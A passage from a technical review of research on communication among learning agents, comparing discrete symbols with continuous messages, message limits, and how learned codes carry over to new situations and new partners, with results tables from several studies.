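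Jha, Faria and colleagues (*s3*, 2026) trained teams of four agents on a task in which each agent receives one number and the team succeeds if any agent lists all the numbers in order. They also tested the same agents in teams of up to 16 without retraining. Teams of four succeeded 93% of the time. Teams of eight succeeded more than 20 times as often as teams of agents trained by imitating successful teams. The advantage lasted up to 12 agents, but every method performed poorly with 16.

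Shorter messages wouldn't remove the main difficulty, that one agent has to collect a number from every teammate. If each number has a 90% chance of reaching that agent, it gets them all 73% of the time in a team of four and 21% in a team of 16.

In November 2026, the AI company Hugging Face reproduced the task with four copies of a small model, as the first part of *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026). A successful team earned a reward of 1, minus up to 0.25 depending on how many tokens its members generated. A failed team earned nothing. Sending a message reduced the reward only through the tokens it used. The table compares the first five of 75 training updates with the last five, using figures from 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment.

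| Measure | First five updates | Last five updates |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 6.56% | 82.34% |
| Messages per team | 3.48 | 6.28 |
| Tokens per team | 12,827 | 8,026 |

The agents sent 80% more messages while generating 37% fewer tokens. The token count includes private reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the messages got shorter. Still, limiting total output doesn't necessarily make agents send fewer messages. By the end of Jha and colleagues' longer training, each agent broadcast exactly once in about 80% of teams, compared with 18% in the Hugging Face run.

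Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, restricted the content of messages instead, without any training. They first compared five ways of passing on an agent's output, from the full text to only the conclusion, and none was best in every setting. Short messages often left out what the next agent needed. For example, a bare conclusion was much less useful when two agents each held half the evidence for a question than in a pipeline where each agent had a fixed role.

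Huang and colleagues' method, PACT, cuts each message to the action taken or needed, the evidence for it, and the result. It used 38.7% fewer tokens on average than the methods they compared it with, and its performance was similar or better in most tests. Cutting the message further, to the result alone, lowered the score on one question-answering test from 69.9 to 64.3 and raised token use by 12.9%. They attribute this to results being ambiguous without their evidence. Their teams had two or four agents, and they didn't test how the savings change as a team grows.

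## Do limited messages carry over to new situations and new partners?

A team of search robots may face a new situation or a new partner. In an unfamiliar building, the robots still share the message code they learned together. A robot that joins from another team doesn't share that code, even if the building is familiar.

A limit on messages could help agents handle new situations without helping them work with new partners. Suppose two teams train separately in the four-room building, and each learns a perfect code with four symbols. There are 24 such codes, so the teams learn the same one about 4% of the time. If a sender from one team works with a receiver from the other, the receiver goes to the right room 25% of the time on average, as often as if it guessed. Limiting the vocabulary doesn't make separate teams use the same symbol for the same room.

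The generalisation bounds cover only familiar situations, so they settle neither case.

### New situations inside one network

Much of the evidence that discrete messages help in new situations comes from 2021 experiments by Liu and colleagues. They took networks made of communicating parts, quantised the messages between those parts, and left the rest unchanged. They then tested the networks on data that differed from the training data.

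One kind of network had a part for each object in a picture and predicted how the objects would move. It faced three changes:

- **Shapes on a 5-by-5 grid.** The network trained with five objects and faced three or two in the tests.
- **Three balls moving under the laws of mechanics.** The balls had a radius of 3 in training and 2 in the test.
- **Eight Atari games.** The test used a different version of each game and a later starting frame.

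Another kind of network had six modules, four of them active at each step. It learned to add numbers followed by 500 blank steps and was tested with 1,000. It also learned to recognise handwritten digits at one image resolution and was tested at others.

Quantised messages improved results on all of these tests, though only moderately on the digits. The Atari scores below measure how often the predicted state was the closest match to the true one.

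| Game | Continuous | Quantised | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.199 | 0.288 | 0.0002 |
| BankHeist | 0.822 | 0.846 | 0.00002 |
| Berzerk | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.066 |
| Boxing | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.69 |
| DoubleDunk | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.044 |
| MsPacman | 0.201 | 0.233 | 0.052 |
| Pong | 0.144 | 0.297 | 0.0004 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

Quantised messages scored higher in every game. Liu and colleagues count six of the gains as statistically significant, but only five have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, and only three would remain significant after correcting for testing eight games. The largest gains were in Pong and Alien, where both networks were wrong most of the time.

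These scores don't show how the networks compared on familiar frames, so part of the gain may be a general improvement. A third network, which answered questions about pictures, improved with no change in the data. Its accuracy on questions about two objects rose from 76% to 88% when it split each message into eight segments, and to 80.5% with a single segment. The grid test also only reduced the number of objects, which leaves less to communicate. Liu and colleagues didn't test more than five because the grid would have been too crowded.

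The communicating parts all belonged to one network. A single loss trained them together, with the gradient copied past the quantiser, and each part worked with the same parts in testing as in training. The results suggest that quantising a receiver's input can help it cope when that input is unusual, but they can't show that agents who learn separately from reward would gain as much. Liu and colleagues also expected symbols to make parts easier to swap, but none of these experiments swapped any.

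The results are also limited as evidence about teams because the quantiser acted on messages that the receiver had already combined, as it did in the later multi-agent experiments. Agents on a radio link have to quantise before sending. When Liu and colleagues instead quantised the separate messages in the movement-predicting network, the network did significantly worse than when they quantised the combined messages, and its results varied widely between runs.

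### Separate agents and unfamiliar objects

*Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023) tested separate agents on unfamiliar objects. Each agent had a pre-trained image network with fixed weights and a small trainable part for messages. The sender saw a picture, and the receiver had to find it among 64 candidates, so guessing would succeed 1.6% of the time.

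One study used seven image networks and trained agents in three arrangements: pairs with the same image network, pairs with different ones, and a community in which every sender worked with every receiver. Each message was 16 numbers, 64 numbers, or one of 256 symbols. The agents learned to use the symbols with Gumbel-softmax. The study then tested the agents on new pictures from 52 classes absent from training, such as fir trees and carpenters.

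| Agents | Pictures | 16 numbers | 64 numbers | One of 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image network | Familiar classes | 99.3% | 98.6% | 78.2% |
| Same image network | New classes | 90.5% | 94.8% | 43.2% |
| Different image networks | Familiar classes | 95.3% | 99.2% | 71.1% |
| Different image networks | New classes | 62.9% | 82.2% | 29.1% |
| Community | Familiar classes | 96.8% | 98.2% | 62.4% |
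| Community | New classes | 72.2% | 72.2% | 25.8% |

With symbols, the community was less accurate on familiar classes than with 64-number messages, and it kept less of that accuracy on new classes (41% compared with 74%). Mahaut and colleagues had expected continuous messages of 16 numbers to generalise better than those of 64 because they were a tighter bottleneck, but the shorter messages did no better and sometimes worse.

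Even if a sender spread its pictures evenly over the 256 symbols, another candidate would share the target's symbol often enough to limit accuracy to about 89%. With 8,192 symbols the limit would be 99.6%, but the community reached only 78.5% on familiar classes and 35.2% on new ones. Larger vocabularies helped steadily, and with fewer than 256 symbols the agents didn't learn at all.

Mahaut and colleagues suspected that the agents had trouble coordinating because the error gradient can't pass through a discrete channel. They tried several other ways to train:

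- **Learning from reward alone (REINFORCE).** Accuracy was 5.6% with 256 symbols and 2.2% with 8,192.
- **Sequences of up to ten symbols, also from reward.** Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing.
- **Nearly discrete vectors.** The sender cut 16 numbers into groups and pushed each group towards a single large value, which lets the gradient through. Pairs improved to 84.4% with the same image network and 82.2% with different ones. The community stayed at 62.7%, and its accuracy on new classes was 24.9%.

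The last result suggests that the blocked gradient was only part of the problem, since restoring it helped the pairs but not the community, and even the pairs still did worse than with continuous messages. Unlike Liu and colleagues' networks, none of these variants used a learned codebook. Liu and colleagues found that their quantiser beat Gumbel-softmax on the adding task, so results for one kind of symbol may not apply to the other.

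### Messages the receiver has never seen

In many systems, a symbol reaches the receiver as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1. With five symbols, the third is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Any two such vectors are the same distance apart, so a symbol's vector gives no clue to its meaning. A receiver that has learned the symbols for "cat" and "truck" can't guess that a new symbol means "deer".

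Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, gave each symbol a learned vector instead of a one-hot vector. The sender still chooses from a finite list, but symbols with similar uses can have similar vectors. The paper showed that one-hot vectors are best under certain conditions, such as when all mistakes are equally serious and all symbols are equally common. Mistakes were not equally serious in a task where a receiver had to reach one of nine landmarks, because going to a wrong landmark near the correct one was a less serious mistake than going to one far away.

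The two kinds of symbol performed almost equally in that task when messages of nine numbers arrived without noise, with returns of −65 and −66. When noise corrupted the messages, learned symbols scored −100 and one-hot symbols −132. The agents had given neighbouring landmarks similar vectors, so a misread message usually still led the receiver close to the right landmark.

In another task, Tucker and colleagues sent the receiver the average of two learned symbols, a message it had never seen. The receiver often went to a point halfway between the two symbols' usual destinations. But in this task, where the target could be anywhere, continuous messages scored higher (−98) than learned symbols (−114) or one-hot symbols (−112).

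A picture game then separated new situations from new messages. The receiver chose between two pictures, so guessing would succeed half the time. Training covered eight of ten classes, leaving out one animal and one vehicle. It also included 100 labelled examples to give agents and people some common meanings. For the continuous and learned-symbol agents, these examples linked pictures to vectors that a language model produced for the class names.

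| Source of the message | Pictures | Continuous | Learned symbols | One-hot symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual partner | Familiar classes | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| Usual partner | New classes | 68% | 66% | 69% |
| Class name | New classes | 55% | 58% | 50% |
| People's descriptions | Familiar classes | 73% | 70% | Not possible |
| People's descriptions | New classes | 53% | 56% | Not possible |

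All three kinds of message did about equally well on new classes with the usual partner. One-hot symbols failed only when the message was new, and they had no way to represent a person's description. Learned symbols and continuous messages both handled new messages, but on new classes they were only a few points better than guessing. The benefit came from arranging messages by meaning, which a finite vocabulary does not guarantee.

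The arrangement also helped people interpret the agents' symbols. Tucker and colleagues showed participants eight learned symbols as labelled points on a map, then asked which of two pictures an unlabelled ninth point referred to. Participants chose correctly 70% of the time.

### Partners who learned from different data

*Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) paired agents that had never trained together. Each agent learned alone to compress and rebuild images. The researchers then measured the error when one agent's decoder rebuilt images that another agent had compressed.

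Each agent trained mainly on one class of image, such as a single handwritten digit. The researchers varied the share of each agent's training images that the other agents had also seen, from 5% to 90%. Continuous agents sent their encoder's vector unchanged, while discrete agents quantised it first, either whole or in segments. For the digits, a vector of 64 numbers became 32 symbols from a codebook of 512, which takes 288 bits instead of 2,048.

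Agents that had not trained together understood each other about as well with one symbol per vector as with continuous messages. With 32 symbols, their average error was 32.1%, 10.6% and 3.7% lower than with continuous messages on the three main image collections, and 7.1% lower on retinal scans. The error generally fell as the number of symbols rose. When agents sent only one symbol, it also tended to fall as the codebook grew. Symbols therefore helped new partners understand each other, but the tightest limits helped least. A lower error doesn't mean that the rebuilt images were recognisable.

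In the published procedure, the listener's decoder receives vectors from the sender's codebook, so the listener never looks up a symbol in its own codebook. Two robots from different teams wouldn't have this help, and if they exchanged only symbol numbers, they would have to swap codebooks first.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the plain continuous agents with variational autoencoders, which also send continuous messages but train with a penalty like IMAC's that pulls the messages towards a fixed normal distribution. When the agents had few training images in common, strangers using these messages made smaller errors than strangers using symbols, and plain continuous messages generally did worst. The penalty gives separately trained agents a common range of messages, which may be why it helped, though Chen and colleagues leave the cause open. The result suggests that restricting the form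 of messages can help strangers even when the messages are continuous.

Symbols also lost their advantage over plain continuous messages when the agents swapped partners during training, and the agents using continuous messages learned fastest. Mahaut and colleagues' agents trained together too, which may help explain why continuous messages did so well in that study. The symbols in that study were also far more limited, at 8 bits per picture.

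In the community that used continuous messages, senders came to send similar messages for the same picture. In the community that used symbols, Mahaut and colleagues informally observed that senders kept separate codes and receivers learned to read them all. This observation is a problem for the argument that a small vocabulary leads agents to a common language.

Mahaut and colleagues also froze the message layers of a trained community and added a newcomer with a different image network. With 64-number messages, every newcomer reached at least 90% accuracy. Newcomers that used symbols learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy, but they needed only five passes through the data, compared with 23 to train the whole community from scratch. The saving is in total training, not in training per agent, because each member of the community handled only about a seventh of the pictures in each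 pass.

### Learning a code before meeting a partner

Agents that can train together still face the joint exploration problem, since neither gains from a code the other doesn't use. *VQEL* (Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) has the sender develop a code alone first. The sender describes an object in four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, reads its own message, and picks the object from 32 candidates. Because the same agent sends and receives the message, the straight-through estimator can carry the gradient past the quantiser.

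The sender then trains with a receiver and learns from reward alone, as in RIAL, but it starts with a working code. The table gives the pair's accuracy with 100 candidates. In the first task, every test picture showed a combination of colour and shape absent from training. The second task used abstract objects with four attributes of ten values each.

| How the agents learned their symbols | New colour–shape combinations | Abstract objects |
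|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax | 82% | 78% |
| Reward alone | 86% | 51% |
| Quantiser, no practice alone | 88% | 28% |
| Gumbel-softmax, sender practised alone | 81–82% | 74–77% |
| Quantiser, sender practised alone | 91% | 86% |
| Quantiser, both agents practised alone | 91% | 90% |

All these agents could send the same 10,000 messages, so the differences come from training. Practice helped only when combined with the quantiser. The 91% accuracy shows that the code carried over to new combinations, but without a score on familiar combinations we can't tell how much accuracy the agents lost. The rival methods all send symbols too, so the experiment can't show whether continuous messages would have done better.

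A code that an agent developed alone didn't carry over to a partner without more training. When only the receiver had practised alone and its weights were then fixed, the pair reached just 14% on the abstract objects, even though the sender could still adapt. When both agents had practised alone, they learned a common code by training together for 50 more passes over the data.

### Understanding a partner but not oneself

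Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, found that agents can work almost perfectly with a partner and still fail with a copy of themselves. Two agents search a 5-by-5 grid that holds two items with different scores. Each sees the score of only one item, and both must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time. At each step, an agent sends one of four symbols (two bits). The agents share no weights, and each has its own table of vectors for the symbols it receives.

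The table shows how often they succeeded with test scores that hadn't appeared in training, though they lay in the same range.

| Training | With a training partner | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, always together | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, sometimes paired with themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents in changing pairs | 97.7% | 94.4% |

The first pair handled new scores easily, so their code carried over to a mildly new situation. But each agent had learned to read only the other's symbols. In the four-room building, one agent could use symbol 1 for room A while its partner used it for room C, and this would cause no problem as long as neither had to read its own messages. An agent is therefore no better prepared to read messages from a copy of itself than from a robot on another team.

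A misread message may be worse than no message. In a harder test, where both items had high scores, agents that could neither send messages nor see each other still succeeded 40% of the time.

Adding a third agent fixed most of the problem, because an agent with several partners benefits from a code they can all read. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also arranged 15 agents in a ring, where each trained with its two neighbours and sometimes with itself. Agents could still cooperate with others they had never met, but their success fell gradually with distance around the ring, as their codes became less alike. When agents did not train with themselves, their messages sometimes resembled a distant agent's more than a neighbour's.

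The agents in the table all had the same two-bit limit, yet their success rates when paired with copies of themselves ranged from 6.5% to 96.8%. The study included no team that used continuous messages, so it can't show whether discrete symbols make new partners easier or harder to understand.

In these experiments, limited messages carried over best to new situations when agents could combine several learned symbols in each message. However, the evidence that such messages beat continuous ones comes from tests within single networks. Between separate agents, a single symbol from a list that didn't represent similarity between symbols did worse than a vector on new objects. With new partners, vocabulary size mattered less than whether the agents already shared something, such as training data, labelled examples or a mutual partner.
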